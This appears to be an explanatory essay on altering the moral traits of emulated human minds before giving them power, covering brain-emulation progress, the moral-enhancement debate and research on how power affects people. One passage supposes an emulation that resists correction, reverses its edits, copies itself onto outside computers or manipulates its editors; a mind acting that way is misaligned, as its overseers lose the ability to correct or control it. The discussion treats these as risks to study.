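# Moral enhancement of emulated minds before granting them power

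## What are emulated minds, and what would it mean to enhance them morally?

An emulated mind, also called an emulation or an upload, is software that reproduces the working of a particular person's brain closely enough to think and behave as that person does. That person is called the original. Moral enhancement is a deliberate change meant to improve someone's motives or moral conduct. Under the proposal, an emulated mind's makers would alter its moral traits before it receives great power, for instance by raising its empathy or strengthening its impulse control. Great power here means control over outcomes that matter to others who can do little to resist or punish whoever holds it.

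Nobody has emulated a human brain, or even a mouse's. The evidence on the proposal therefore comes from living people, animals, small simulated brains and philosophical argument, and it is often unclear how much of it applies to software. Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom published a technical roadmap for whole brain emulation in 2008, but the field is still small. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues estimated in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* that fewer than 500 people worldwide worked directly on brain emulation.

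### From a brain to a program

Researchers first record the neurons (nerve cells) of a living brain in action, using electrodes or fluorescent markers that glow as cells fire, and switch chosen neurons on and off to see what changes elsewhere. They then map the brain, which destroys it. They preserve it with chemicals, cut it into slices a few tens of nanometres thick, and photograph each slice with an electron microscope. Software traces every neuron from slice to slice, and people correct its errors. The result is a connectome, a wiring diagram that shows which neurons connect to which and through how many synapses, the junctions where one neuron signals to another. A person emulated this way would be dead before the emulation started, so researchers could compare the two only through records made beforehand.

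A wiring diagram does not run by itself. It lacks the strength and delay of each synapse and the electrical properties of each cell, as the neuroscientist Patrick Mineault explains (Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*). Modellers guess these values, borrow them from other experiments or fit them to recordings. The usual shortcut is the "leaky integrate-and-fire" neuron, whose voltage V obeys

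τ · dV/dt = −(V − V₀) + I

Here V₀ is the resting voltage, τ sets how fast the charge leaks away, and I is the input from other cells. When V reaches a threshold, the neuron fires and V resets. Each time neuron j fires, the input to neuron i changes by w × Aᵢⱼ and then fades. Aᵢⱼ is the number of synapses from j to i in the wiring diagram, with a minus sign if j is inhibitory. Philip Shiu and colleagues published the best-known model of a fly's brain in 2024. It uses the same τ and threshold for every neuron and a single value of w for the whole brain, which the team found by trial and error.

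The last stage gives the model a simulated body. The body's senses feed the sensory neurons, the motor output moves the body, and the movement changes what the senses pick up next.

Zanichelli and colleagues reserve the word "emulation" for a model that produces the right behaviour from the same internal causes as the brain it copies, and call a model that only matches the behaviour a simulation. In their example, a language model trained on somebody's diary could imitate the writer's style and opinions but, if asked about a childhood event that the diary leaves out, would probably make something up. An emulation would have the memory or report that it had none. The difference matters for moral character because an imitation of a kind person might be kind in every situation its training covered, and we still wouldn't know how it would act in a position of power that the person never held.

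### How far the work has come

Complete connectomes exist only for small animals. There are about ten for the nematode worm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons. In October 2024 the FlyWire Consortium published the connectome of an adult female fruit fly's brain, with 139,255 neurons and over 50 million synapses. On 3 September 2026 an international team published one covering the male's brain and nerve cord, the insect's equivalent of a spinal cord. It contains more than 166,000 neurons, according to Live Science's *New map of a male fly central nervous system*. The MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology, one of the groups involved, announced the map in *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system* (2026) as the first chance to compare the sexes synapse by synapse. Male and female flies fight differently, so the comparison may eventually link a disposition like aggression to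 particular circuits.

Mapping of mammalian brains is far behind. The largest dense reconstruction from a mouse is a cubic millimetre of visual cortex, about 0.2 per cent of the brain, with some 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses. Software detected the synapses, and people have proofread only a small fraction of the volume. The human equivalent is a cubic millimetre of temporal cortex, less than a millionth of the brain, in which people have fully checked 104 of roughly 16,000 neurons. Costs are falling fast, though. The first worm connectome cost an estimated $16,500 per neuron, and recent work on zebrafish larvae about $100. *Building Brains on a Computer*, an Asimov Press essay by a co-author of the 2025 report, estimates that a full mouse map would take about five years and $100 million. A 2023 Wellcome Trust report had estimated up to 17 years and at least $7 billion for the proofreading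 alone.

Recording neural activity is the harder problem. No team has recorded more than 90 per cent of any animal's neurons at once, cell by cell, and Zanichelli and colleagues expect this to stay extremely difficult in mammals for the foreseeable future. Anyone emulating a human would have to infer from anatomy how most of the cells behave, and nobody yet knows how to do that. In 2024, researchers at Fudan University ran a model with all 86 billion human neurons on 14,000 graphics processors, simulating about five minutes of brain time at 1/120th of natural speed. They extrapolated its wiring from an MRI scan of one researcher's brain and gave each neuron five to ten times fewer synapses than a real one has. The run showed that computers can simulate that many neurons, but the model did not copy the researcher's mind.

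On 8 March 2026, Michael Andregg, chief executive of the San Francisco start-up Eon Systems, wrote on X: "We've uploaded a fruit fly." A video showed a virtual fly walking towards food, stopping to groom itself and then eating. Two days later, Eon Systems published a technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026). Shiu, who now works at the company, and his colleagues had connected his 2024 brain model to an existing physics simulation of a fly's body. Every 15 milliseconds, the program turns events in the virtual world, such as a leg touching sugar, into activity in the matching sensory neurons and computes how that activity spreads through about 140,000 model neurons. It then reads the activity of a few output neurons and commands the body to walk, turn, groom or feed.

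The brain model controls less of the simulated fly's behavior than a viewer would think. Controllers that had already learned to imitate real flies move the legs, and the brain model only triggers those controllers. Eon's staff chose by hand how strongly each output neuron acts on the body, and they call the model's visual activity "somewhat decorative". According to *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet*, an essay written in response, a few fixed rules (groom when dusty, feed at sugar, otherwise walk) could have produced much the same video without the connectome.

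Bing Wen Brunton of the University of Washington and her colleagues soon attached a worm's connectome to a virtual fly body. They used reinforcement learning (training by reward) to fit an artificial network between the worm's motor neurons and the fly's leg muscles, and the hybrid walked. In The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*, Srinivas Turaga of the Janelia Research Campus doubts that Eon's model is any more accurate than a random network would be, since the company has not published the specifics. The article reports that Eon also trained its system by reinforcement learning, whereas Eon describes setting links by hand and training controllers by imitation. In either case, the skill of walking comes from outside the connectome. Shiu conceded to The Transmitter that the result was "not a full blown copy of a fly". According to Mindplex's *So has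 a fruit fly been uploaded?*, Kenneth Hayworth, president of the Brain Preservation Foundation and a private adviser to Eon, had urged the company not to claim an upload without very good evidence.

The demonstration still has some value. The 2024 brain model underneath it predicted which neurons respond to sugar or to touch on the antennae, and its activity matched recordings from real flies reasonably well, which is striking given how crude its simulated cells are. But the model largely lacks hunger, arousal, hormones and learning, the parts of a fly that come closest to motives. Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* proposes a better test, which is to compare the activity inside the model with the activity inside a living fly and ask whether the model carries the memories of one individual. New demonstrations followed the male map in September 2026, with fly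 connectomes apparently playing video games. Mineault traced the code where he could and found that most of them had no complete path from sensation to movement. In some, a flexible program trained on top of the connectome was playing the game.

Eon plans to emulate a mouse within two years, according to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*. That is hard to believe, since one optimist estimates that the wiring diagram alone will take five years. In the Asimov Press essay, the same optimist finds it plausible that a human brain will run on a computer within the next few decades.

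### Two disputed assumptions

Almost all writing about emulated people assumes that the copy behaves as the person did. Anna Salamon, who works on the risks of advanced AI, asks for a copy so exact that it has your behaviours, your goals and your voice (Salamon, in *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*). Whether a practical scan could produce such a copy depends on which biological details matter, which Zanichelli and colleagues treat as an open empirical question. Connections between neurons may be enough, or the model may also need hormones, the supporting cells called glia, or individual molecules.

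Commenters on *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* disagreed about how much error a brain emulation could tolerate. Some pointed out that artificial neural networks survive pruning, rounding and added noise, and that biological networks evolved in even noisier conditions. Others replied that systematic errors, unlike random ones, do not cancel out. A tiny dose of LSD, for example, changes the whole mind by acting on the same signalling system throughout the brain. The second argument seems stronger when it comes to character. An emulation that modelled one neuromodulator (a chemical that adjusts the activity of many neurons at once) with a slight error throughout the brain might speak and remember like the original but be colder or more reckless, and a brief conversation would not reveal the difference.

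The other assumption is that an emulation may be conscious. People who think consciousness is a matter of how a brain processes information expect a good enough emulation to have it. Those who tie consciousness to living tissue expect the emulation to act like the person but feel nothing. There is already disagreement about the emulated fly. Phonandroid's *Le cerveau d'une mouche a-t-il vraiment été transféré dans un ordinateur ?* (2026) reports that Andregg believes his fly is conscious in a limited way. Mineault says that virtual fly brains are not conscious. There is no agreed test that could settle the question.

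The case for improving an emulation's motives requires only the first assumption, because a powerful emulation with bad motives would be dangerous whether or not it felt anything. Whether its makers may edit it, run it repeatedly or switch it off depends heavily on the second.

### What software permits

A mind that runs as software could be copied like any other file. Its owners can save a snapshot of it, called a saved state, and start any number of identical copies from that snapshot. Each copy is a separate mind, and the copies diverge as their experiences differ. Salamon observes that if computers keep accumulating before the first emulation works, the number of copies could quickly reach billions.

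Faster hardware would also run the mind faster. In Salamon's example, a country is four years ahead of its rivals and its emulations run a thousand times faster than a brain, which gives them four thousand years of thinking time within that lead. The Fudan run used far simpler cells and was still 120 times slower than real time, so early emulations might be slower than people.

Unlike a living person, an emulation could save its state on a very good day and restart from it whenever its mood or aims had shifted. Salamon adds that "Big Brother" could do the same to somebody else, to keep that person's goals from changing. An owner could also delete a copy, perhaps while other copies keep running, and people disagree about whether that is a death.

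Emulation matters for moral change mainly because it gives operators access to the inside of a brain. The best recordings from living mice reach about a million neurons, around 1 per cent of the brain. In an emulation, every voltage and synaptic strength is a number in memory that the operators can read and overwrite at any instant. Below, an "edit" means a change made directly to those numbers or to the structure of the network, rather than one that comes about through experience. However, someone can know all the numbers in a brain model without knowing which of them make the emulated person patient.

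### Moral enhancement, and who has proposed it for emulations

The philosopher Thomas Douglas brought moral enhancement into bioethics in 2008. On his account, people morally enhance themselves when they change themselves in a way they can reasonably expect to give them better motives, taken together, than they would otherwise have had. Much of the later debate concerns moral bioenhancement, the use of biomedical means such as drugs or brain stimulation for the same purpose. These methods are new, but people also pursue that purpose through upbringing, religious practice and reflection.

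Direct moral enhancement changes particular motives or dispositions, for example by making someone more generous or less inclined to violence. Indirect enhancement improves the capacities people use to reach their own moral judgements, such as noticing bias in themselves, reasoning clearly or imagining how a decision will affect a stranger. Whoever carries out a direct enhancement must decide which motives count as better, whereas indirect enhancement leaves that judgement to the enhanced mind, which may reach conclusions its makers dislike. Some traits fit both categories, such as empathy, which is both a motive to help and a way of finding out what other people need. An emulation could be enhanced in either way, by editing it or by ordinary teaching, which could run at high speed.

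Writers on AI risk were the first to work out what this could mean for uploads. Carl Shulman's 2010 paper *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* argues that competition would favour groups of related copies willing to sacrifice themselves for the group. It also describes how an owner might test copies from a saved state to find reliable ones. Groups of such copies could coordinate far better than human organisations, which Shulman thought might ease global problems but also put human values at greater risk.

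Salamon's talk, which presents joint work with Shulman, considers using emulations as a stepping stone to safe artificial general intelligence (AI able to do the full range of human intellectual work). She sees it as an advantage that emulations start out with human values and are a "relatively known quantity". Operators could test and retest one person from the same starting point, then place copies in carefully limited roles. She is warier of editing the minds than of selecting and restricting them, and warns that once editing starts, "the brains can become inhuman fast".

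In chapter 12 of *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom called the editing option "emulation modulation". He reasoned that an emulation would inherit its original's values, so engineers could adjust those values with the digital equivalent of psychoactive drugs instead of building them from nothing. Drugs already shift human motives to a limited extent, and he expected the search for better drugs to go faster in software, because experimenters could run controlled trials and reach every part of the brain directly. He left open whether such methods could ever be precise enough to keep a mind safe while its intelligence grew far beyond the human level.

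He also saw that ethical concerns about experimenting on emulated people could reduce safety. Scruples or regulation might slow research into their motives while work on making them smarter continued, and less scrupulous teams might take the lead.

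## Why improve a mind's morals before giving it power?

The best-known argument for moral bioenhancement, published by the philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu in 2008, concerns the whole human race. They argue that people find it much easier to cause great harm than to do an equal amount of good, and that science keeps increasing the harm one person or a small group can do, for example with nuclear or biological weapons. Among billions of people, a few will always want to do such harm unless nearly everyone is morally enhanced, which no existing method can achieve. In their view, scientific progress is therefore in one respect a change for the worse. Cognitive enhancement, which means improving memory, concentration or reasoning by drugs, implants or other means, adds to the danger by speeding up that progress. They conclude that if safe and effective moral enhancement is ever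 developed, it should be compulsory.

*Unfit for the Future* (2012) also applies the argument to climate change and global poverty, where the problem is that ordinary people care mostly about those near them and the immediate future. Both versions assume that power is spread over billions of people, and the argument changes a good deal when a few emulations hold that power.

### How much harm one mind can do

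Persson and Savulescu illustrated their claim that it is easier to harm people than to help them with the 2007 Virginia Tech shooting, in which one man killed 32 people within minutes. They thought it was almost never possible to save 32 lives that quickly. The bioethicist John Harris (2010), in *Moral Enhancement and Freedom*, called this absurd. In December 2009 a passenger on a flight to Detroit overpowered a man who was trying to set off a bomb, and probably saved all 290 people on board. Politicians can vote for vaccines or famine relief in a few minutes and save far more.

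In *Getting Moral Enhancement Right*, Persson and Savulescu (2011) replied that opportunities to save many people are rare. Most drivers could plough into a crowd on any day, but they can save a crowd only when something else already threatens it. Persson and Savulescu added that rescuers deserve only part of the credit for the years a rescued person goes on to live, since those years depend on countless other conditions, whereas a killer takes all of them away. This is hard to reconcile with their own definition of a benefit as an act that leaves people better off than they would have been without it, since by that definition a rescue is worth every year that follows. The point about opportunities is stronger, and so is a point about permanence. One act could make worthwhile life on Earth impossible forever, which they call Ultimate Harm, but no single act could guarantee that such life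 continues.

A ruler has more opportunities to do good than a driver. An emulation in charge of health budgets might save thousands of people in an ordinary week. This narrows the gap between its opportunities to do good and to do harm, but it doesn't reduce the danger of permanent harm. Persson and Savulescu also point out that laws and security measures discourage pilots, doctors and chefs from killing the people who depend on them. A mind with great power faces few such checks. On balance, the claim about harm is stronger for a powerful emulation than for the general public.

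The claim about technology is much stronger for emulations, because one emulation could become a large population of fast copies. Human terrorists need accomplices, who may lose their nerve or go to the police. Copies started from one saved state all begin with the same aims, including any bad ones.

### A few minds instead of billions

The claim that some people are bound to be malevolent is weaker when only a few people are emulated. Suppose that one person in a million would use a weapon of mass destruction if they had one. That would be 8,000 of the world's eight billion people. If ten people were picked at random for emulation, the chance of including one such person would be about 1 in 100,000, and sensible makers would not pick at random. Copying the ten hardly changes that chance at first, because a new copy of a decent person is also decent.

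Choosing the originals well would therefore achieve much of what Persson and Savulescu wanted from moral enhancement. It would not remove the faults that decent people share, or prevent whatever effects holding power has on them. A voter who cares little about distant strangers has only one vote, but an equally indifferent mind that controls a country's food supply could starve many of those strangers without malice. The case for editing a well-chosen emulation has to rest on faults of this kind.

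Morally enhancing emulated minds does not require reaching everybody, which was the hardest part of the original proposal. Harris pointed out that Persson and Savulescu need an enhancement that covers all of humanity, since one malevolent person could be enough to cause a catastrophe, but they expect it only to reduce malevolence. The philosophers Allen Buchanan and Powell object in their 2018 book *The Evolution of Moral Progress* that biomedical enhancement could solve global problems only if governments carried it out fast and worldwide, with serious risks of unintended consequences and coercion. Both objections lose most of their force if a laboratory has to change only ten minds. They apply again if anyone else can run an emulation without the edits, as a thief could after stealing a state saved before they were made.

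Harris also accuses Persson and Savulescu of wanting to put cognitive enhancement on hold, perhaps for a very long time, while people die of diseases that cleverer scientists might have cured. They deny it, arguing that finding ways to enhance morality will take a lot of science, so a halt would defeat their purpose. They later said that technological progress has been for the worse overall since it made Ultimate Harm possible, as long as people cannot handle its products responsibly. For an emulation, extra speed and copies take the place of cognitive enhancement. Its makers could run one copy at ordinary speed while they worked on its character, and everybody else's research would continue. The delay would still have a downside if fast emulations could have cured diseases in the meantime, or if a less careful rival was close behind.

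### Weakening the worst emotions

Douglas (2008), in *Moral Enhancement*, argued that biomedical enhancement is not always wrong, and he needed only one acceptable example to show it. He chose weakening what he calls counter-moral emotions, such as a strong aversion to certain racial groups or the impulse towards violent aggression. Almost everyone would count these emotions as bad motives, or they interfere with good motives of every kind, whether the best motives turn out to be sympathy, sound reasoning or a mixture of the two. This approach does not require settling what goodness is, because very different moral theories agree that most people would be better with less of either emotion.

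Douglas imagines a man called Smith, who has some bad motives and could take a pill that weakens the emotions responsible. He stipulates that the pill has no other effects and that Smith chooses it freely and for the best possible reasons. Douglas thinks Smith has much the same reason to take it as another person has to work on her temper through reflection. He considers objections, such as that the means are unnatural or that Smith would lose part of his identity, and finds none that clearly outweighs this reason.

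The same assumptions are hard to accept for an emulation. Nobody knows whether an edit could weaken one emotion and leave everything else alone, and a mind that can have power only if it accepts the edit is choosing under pressure. The impulse to violence would also matter less in a ruler, who usually does harm by giving orders, often calmly. Weakening it would protect a ruler's subjects less than it would protect the people around a man who gets into fights. Racial aversion would matter more in a ruler because, as Douglas notes, it can bias people who are honestly trying to weigh competing claims, and weighing claims is a large part of governing.

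Douglas also considers what happens when people can see each other's motives. In his example, two fishermen agree to limit their catch. Neither can count the other's fish, but each knows the other's character, and one of them is purely selfish. If the selfish man knows that his partner will overfish, he gets a payoff of 5 by keeping the agreement and 1 by overfishing, so he keeps it. If he knows that his partner will keep the agreement, he gets 10 by keeping it too and 11 by overfishing, so he overfishes. His partner's good character has made him behave worse. Douglas then changes the payoffs so that the selfish man does best by copying his partner, which means the partner's honesty makes him behave better. Douglas concludes that moral enhancement is unlikely to increase free-riding overall.

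That conclusion is less certain for an emulation in power. Living people can mostly hide their motives, but an emulation's makers would probably want to publish its edits and test results to win public trust. A hostile government could read the same documents to learn which threats the emulation would never carry out.

### Is better reasoning enough?

Harris thinks moral enhancement is already available, in the form of upbringing, education and anything else that improves thinking in general. In his view, racial prejudice rests on false beliefs that people can correct, unlike a brute reaction such as a fear of spiders. He credits education, public disapproval and law with greatly reducing racism in the last hundred years. He doubts that any direct intervention could weaken people's aversion to the innocent while leaving intact their aversion to murderers and torturers, which he thinks morality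 needs. He also objects that such interventions would take away the freedom to do wrong.

Persson and Savulescu agree that knowledge helps against racism, but they don't think it removes xenophobia, which they believe flared up again in Yugoslavia and Rwanda in the 1990s. Harris himself says people are "lamentably bad" at doing what they know they should, and it is unclear how more knowledge would help someone who already knows what is right. Persson and Savulescu's sharpest example is paedophilia. Hormonal castration lowers the risk of offending, and they say no cognitive method works as well. They admit that it also takes away sexual enjoyment, and this kind of bluntness worries Harris. Douglas (2011), in *Moral Enhancement via Direct Emotion Modulation*, argues that Harris has shown only that altering emotions directly is sometimes wrong. He concedes that one of Harris's concerns, that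 people might alter emotions in ways that lead to moral decline, could grow into a more serious objection.

Emulation lends Harris's view some support. If an emulation ran fast enough, it could spend the equivalent of years studying, arguing and meeting people unlike itself before it received any power, without any change to its parameters. Harris also repeats the astronomer Martin Rees's warning that a merely incompetent person could cause a disaster. A well-meaning emulation with poor judgement could cause a very large one. Persson and Savulescu accept this, and claim only that moral enhancement is necessary to remove the danger, not that it is sufficient.

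Harris's main reason for putting intelligence first works badly for emulated minds. He expects cleverer scientists to produce vaccines and other defences in time to meet new threats, which requires plenty of clever people who are free to do that work. If one emulation and its copies are the cleverest and most powerful minds, there may be nobody left to protect everyone else from them. And if the emulation is callous, better reasoning will make it better at getting its way. Teaching it to think well is still worth doing. Persson and Savulescu ask why anyone should have to choose between improving intelligence and improving morals, and in *Moral Bioenhancement, Freedom and Reason* (2016) they argue that effective moral bioenhancement depends on moral reasoning.

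### Culture and institutions

Buchanan and Powell think that Persson and Savulescu underrate culture. They argue that hostility to outsiders is a conditional response that develops when people grow up with signs of infectious disease or scarcity, or in a culture that teaches them to fear other groups. People can change those conditions, and where they have done so, moral concern has spread well beyond the tribe. Buchanan and Powell do not object in principle to biomedical methods, but they expect these to play no major part in moral progress.

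Persson and Savulescu (2019), in *The evolution of moral progress and biomedical moral enhancement*, reply that safer conditions may only make people willing to trade with outsiders, without caring about them for their own sake. Hostility can also lie dormant during peace and return with the next threat. Voters who don't already care are unlikely to support laws that would make rich countries help the poor. They describe biomedical enhancement as one part of a programme that would include social and cultural change, and say that nobody has done enough research to judge how well it would work.

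An emulation's makers would control everything it experienced, so they could give it the safe and friendly surroundings that Buchanan and Powell recommend. Once in power, it would have rivals, and probably people who wanted to switch it off. Such conditions bring out hostility to outsiders, and to an emulation, biological humans may be the outsiders. Institutions would also have less control over it. Buchanan and Powell consider the threat of punishment a much stronger influence on conduct than oxytocin, a hormone researchers have tested as a way to increase trust, but that threat would not be credible to a mind too powerful to punish. Their case for culture is therefore convincing for whole populations but much less so for a single ruler, unless institutions can keep any one mind from becoming that powerful.

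### Enhancement as an entry requirement

Emma Gordon and Ragonese, in *Cognitive and Moral Enhancement* (2022), propose a two-stage plan that would make moral enhancement a condition of cognitive enhancement for the public. Governments would first allow cognitive enhancement only for researchers working on moral enhancement, after psychological profiling to exclude dangerous people. Once those researchers had produced a safe and effective moral enhancement, everyone could have it, and anyone who also wanted cognitive enhancement would have to take it first. Both would be voluntary, but the condition would give people who care little about their morals a reason to improve them.

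A looser precedent ties the duty to a role. Hughes (2007), in *Virtue Engineering*, asked why drivers, who already have a duty not to drink, should not also have a duty to take modafinil, a drug that keeps people awake, when they are tired. Drivers have temporary power over strangers, and people who govern have it on a far larger scale. Extending the idea to political office raises a worry that Gordon and Ragonese take from the philosopher Robert Sparrow, that morally enhanced people would end up with more than their share of political influence. Sparrow also thinks that sorting people into morally better and worse conflicts with the ideal of equality.

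Anyone who made moral enhancement a condition of power for emulations would be choosing the outcome that Sparrow fears. The rule would be easier to enforce on emulations than on politicians, because unenhanced politicians can campaign against it, whereas an emulation runs only if somebody starts it. Gordon and Ragonese concede that, in their own scheme, the first researchers to become cleverer would not yet have had any moral enhancement. They rely on the small size of the group and on the profiling. Makers of emulations would have the same problem if they used fast emulated scientists to work out how to edit the others.

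### Does the enhancement have to come first?

We can still choose to morally enhance emulations before giving them power. It is too late to do this for humanity as a whole, because nuclear weapons already exist and Persson and Savulescu see almost no chance of undoing our destructive power.

If the makers give an emulation power before improving its morals, it may do something terrible in the meantime. They also lose the ability to insist on improvement, because a mind that nobody can resist will change only if it wants to, and the minds that most need improvement may be the least interested in it. Some might agree for poor reasons, such as wanting to be popular, and could still become better. Douglas describes a neo-Nazi who goes to an anti-Semitic rally out of hatred, finds his fellow protesters sickening and comes home with better motives. But hoping that rulers will ask for improvement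 is a weak safeguard. Before granting power, the makers can also undo a bad edit by restoring a saved state, but afterwards the emulation may stop them.

Waiting until the mind has power would let its makers see how it behaves and correct the faults it really has. They could keep some of this advantage by granting power in small amounts that they can still take back, and making any necessary changes between grants. The enhancement needs to come before the mind can refuse it. The mind might become able to refuse earlier than the makers intend, for instance if a fast emulation learns to copy itself onto outside computers or manipulate the staff editing it.

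Improving a mind's morals before giving it power is not enough to protect people. A ruler who took a drug to improve their morals could stop taking it once in office. An edit to an emulation would last longer, but an emulation that controlled its own hardware could reverse it. An early edit therefore works only if the edited mind wants to keep it.

The makers will not have had moral enhancement themselves. Oxford Uehiro Centre's *Moral enhancement won't work for the very reason it is claimed to* (2014), a blog post on Persson and Savulescu's book, objects to the whole idea on these grounds. If people are as morally defective as the two philosophers say, any policy they write before being enhanced will have the same defects, yet it would be hasty to enhance anyone before there is a policy. The objection is serious for emulations because a handful of people would set the standard and every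 copy would inherit their mistakes. It doesn't show that the project is impossible, since people with faults often recognise better conduct than their own and bring up children who surpass them. But a maker biased towards one country or religion may see that bias in an emulation as good character and leave it in. The kind of profiling Gordon and Ragonese suggest would not catch this, since they mean it to exclude deeply dangerous people, not merely flawed ones.

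## Does power corrupt, and could editing prevent it?

Choosing decent people to emulate would not be enough if power makes decent people worse. The historian Lord Acton wrote that power tends to corrupt, and many rulers seem to prove him right. But a ruler can behave badly for at least four reasons, and editing would need to address each one differently.

### Four explanations of bad rulers

Acton's remark suggests that power changes people. Adam Galinsky and colleagues defend this view in *From power to action* (2003), assuming that most people experience power at some point and that it has "metamorphic effects" on them. If so, an emulation's good conduct before it takes office is poor evidence of how it will behave ten years later, and making it kinder beforehand helps only if the added kindness lasts. The editor should then look for whatever in the brain responds to holding power, and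 weaken that response.

Power may instead reveal what people were like all along. An employee who has to be polite to the boss can stop after becoming the boss. An opinion article in the Star Tribune argues that the presidency didn't corrupt Richard Nixon, who had already admitted to questionable conduct as a lawyer, and that it brought out the best in Abraham Lincoln, who listened to ordinary citizens' concerns for hours every week. These two examples aren't enough to establish the idea. If power does reveal character, the editor should change the traits themselves and strengthen whatever keeps a person decent when nobody can punish them. The hard part is finding faults before granting power, because people with little power have good reasons to hide them.

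Power may also attract the wrong people. Scientific American's *When Power Turns Toxic* describes research by Kibeom Lee and his colleagues, who found that people who score high on Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy tend to score low on honesty and humility. The article claims such people will do almost anything for wealth and dominance. But according to Dorf on Law's *Avoiding the Perils of Power* (2016), the psychologist Dacher Keltner has found that considerate people are more likely than sociopaths to gain power in many settings, because others prefer to give it to someone who will use it for the common good. Some benevolent people want power too. The *Allure of Power Appendix* (2025) gives the statistics of an experiment in which people bought power over others. Benevolent buyers seem to have responded more strongly than selfish ones to how much their power could increase other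 people's earnings. An emulation's makers could turn down anyone who seemed too keen to rule, which would be less risky than editing the ambition out of a bad candidate.

Finally, the job may reward bad conduct. A ruler who can take public money without risk faces a temptation that most people never do, and one with ruthless rivals may lose office by being gentle. Editing would be nearly useless against these pressures unless it removed the desire for whatever the job offers, and making a ruler gentler might only let a harsher one take over. In Management Issues, John Antonakis, a leadership researcher at the University of Lausanne, recommends limiting how much power and discretion leaders have.

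Power may corrupt leaders, but corrupt people may also be the ones who seek office. Bendahan and colleagues point out in *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone* (2015) that watching real leaders cannot separate the two causes. Psychologists therefore assign power at random. Leaders and followers then start out alike on average, so any difference in their conduct cannot come from the kind of person who wants to lead.

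### Approach and inhibition

The most influential account of how power changes people is Keltner, Gruenfeld and Anderson's *Power, Approach, and Inhibition* (2003). It defines power as a person's relative capacity to change how others fare, by giving or withholding resources or by punishing. As Psych Safety's *Power, Approach, and Inhibition* explains, this definition separates power from status (the respect others grant), authority (which comes with an official role) and dominance (behaviour aimed at gaining power). An emulation that controlled a country's electricity grid would have power even if nobody respected it or had given it an official role.

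According to the theory, powerful people receive more rewards and have more freedom to act, which activates approach, the tendency to go after things one wants. As a result, they feel better, pay more attention to rewards, think more quickly and automatically, and act with less restraint. People with little power face threats, punishment and social constraint, which activate inhibition, the tendency to stop and check for danger. According to the same psychologists' working paper *Power, Approach and Inhibition* (2000), the powerless therefore feel worse, watch for threats, pay attention to other people's interests, reason more deliberately and hold back in company.

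If this is right, powerless people are considerate partly because they depend on others. Someone who gains power can do harm without becoming cruel, just by ceasing to notice people they no longer depend on. The theory also allows that power may reveal character, since a person who acts with less restraint may do more of what they always wanted to do. Sturm and Antonakis (2015) accept both possibilities in their research review, *Interpersonal Power*. They report that power usually brings a sense of entitlement but that its consequences are not always bad.

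An editor who took the theory literally could strengthen inhibition, so that a powerful emulation went on thinking as if it depended on others. According to the theory, this would also make it unhappy and alert to threats, and a ruler who sees threats everywhere may be more dangerous than a careless one. If emulations are conscious, the edit would also keep it permanently uneasy for other people's benefit. "Approach" and "inhibition" each name a bundle of feelings, habits of attention and ways of thinking, so an editor who knows that power affects the bundle still doesn't know which connections to change. Some of the evidence also concerns social class rather than power. Keltner writes in Fair Observer that he began with social class when he set out to test whether power reduces compassion, but a rich person may have no power over anyone in particular.

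### Feeling powerful

Many experiments on power create only a feeling of it. In *Power and Perspectives Not Taken* (2006), Galinsky and colleagues asked 57 people to write about a time when they had power over someone, or when someone had power over them. Each then drew a capital E on their forehead. A third of those who recalled having power drew it so that it looked right to themselves and backwards to anyone facing them, compared with 12 per cent of the others. The paper concluded that power makes people less likely to take another person's point of view.

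This result has not held up. *Many Labs 3* (Ebersole, Atherton and colleagues, 2016) repeated this experiment and others with students at many universities. FORRT's *Power and Perspectives Not Taken*, an entry in an online register of replications, lists that attempt as a failure and records no successful one. *Direct and Conceptual Replications of Galinsky Et Al. (2006) Experiment 1* (Calin-Jageman and Kasprzyk, 2017) reports further attempts, in person and with online samples in the United States and Britain. Only the American online sample showed a trend in the predicted direction. The overall odds ratio was 0.85, where 1 means no effect, with a margin of error from 0.55 to 1.33. A modest effect is still possible, but these results give little reason to believe in one. Making an emulation better at seeing other points of view may still be worthwhile, but this experiment is no longer a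 good reason to think power would take that ability away.

Jeremy Hogeveen, Michael Inzlicht and Sukhvinder Obhi studied how power affects motor resonance in *Power changes how the brain responds to others* (2014). Motor resonance is the activation of similar brain networks when a person performs an action and when they watch someone else perform it. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Power Can Literally Go to Your Head*, the researchers randomly assigned people to write about having power, being under someone's power, or the previous day. Everyone then watched a video of a person squeezing a rubber ball while the researchers stimulated their brains with magnetic pulses and measured the response. People who had written about having power showed less resonance than those who had written about lacking it.

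The Association for Psychological Science describes this as power impeding the brain's "empathic functioning", a much broader claim than an experiment on watching a hand squeeze a ball can support. The experiment did not test whether people with less resonance treated anyone worse. The Varsity (2014), the University of Toronto's student newspaper, reported that the study needed repeating with more participants and that nobody yet knew how power affected resonance. It also reported Inzlicht's view that everyone has the mental capacity for empathy and that using it depends on motivation. If he is right, an editor who increased resonance would be trying to fix a capacity that still works.

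Both experiments had participants recall having power, and people who have just written an essay about being in charge may guess what the researchers expect and act accordingly. Giurge, van Dijke and colleagues raise the same objection to most of the field's experiments in *Does power corrupt the mind?* (2019), including those that cast people as managers and subordinates. *Notes on the Psychology of Power*, an annotated bibliography, says the studies it lists mostly involve small shifts of power in university settings. It also advises checking any paper connected with Diederik Stapel, a Dutch social psychologist who fabricated data.

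### Giving people real power over money

Bendahan and colleagues avoided the guessing problem by giving students power over each other's pay. In their first experiment, they randomly chose 162 of 478 business students in Switzerland as leaders. Each leader had one or three followers and made a single anonymous choice. By default, the leader earned 220 points and each follower 190. The leader could instead give up 10 points to make the payouts more equal, or gain 50 points while the followers lost 60 in total. Some leaders had a fourth option, to gain 150 points while their followers lost 180 in total.

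Giurge and colleagues ran the same game for euros with students at another European university and analysed the choices of 149 leaders. The table gives the share of leaders who enriched themselves at their followers' expense. The figures for Bendahan and colleagues are statistical model estimates, and those for Giurge and colleagues are simple counts.

| Followers | Payout options | Bendahan and colleagues | Giurge and colleagues |
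|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 39% | 24% |
| 3 | 3 | 61% | 26% |
| 1 | 4 | 59% | 53% |
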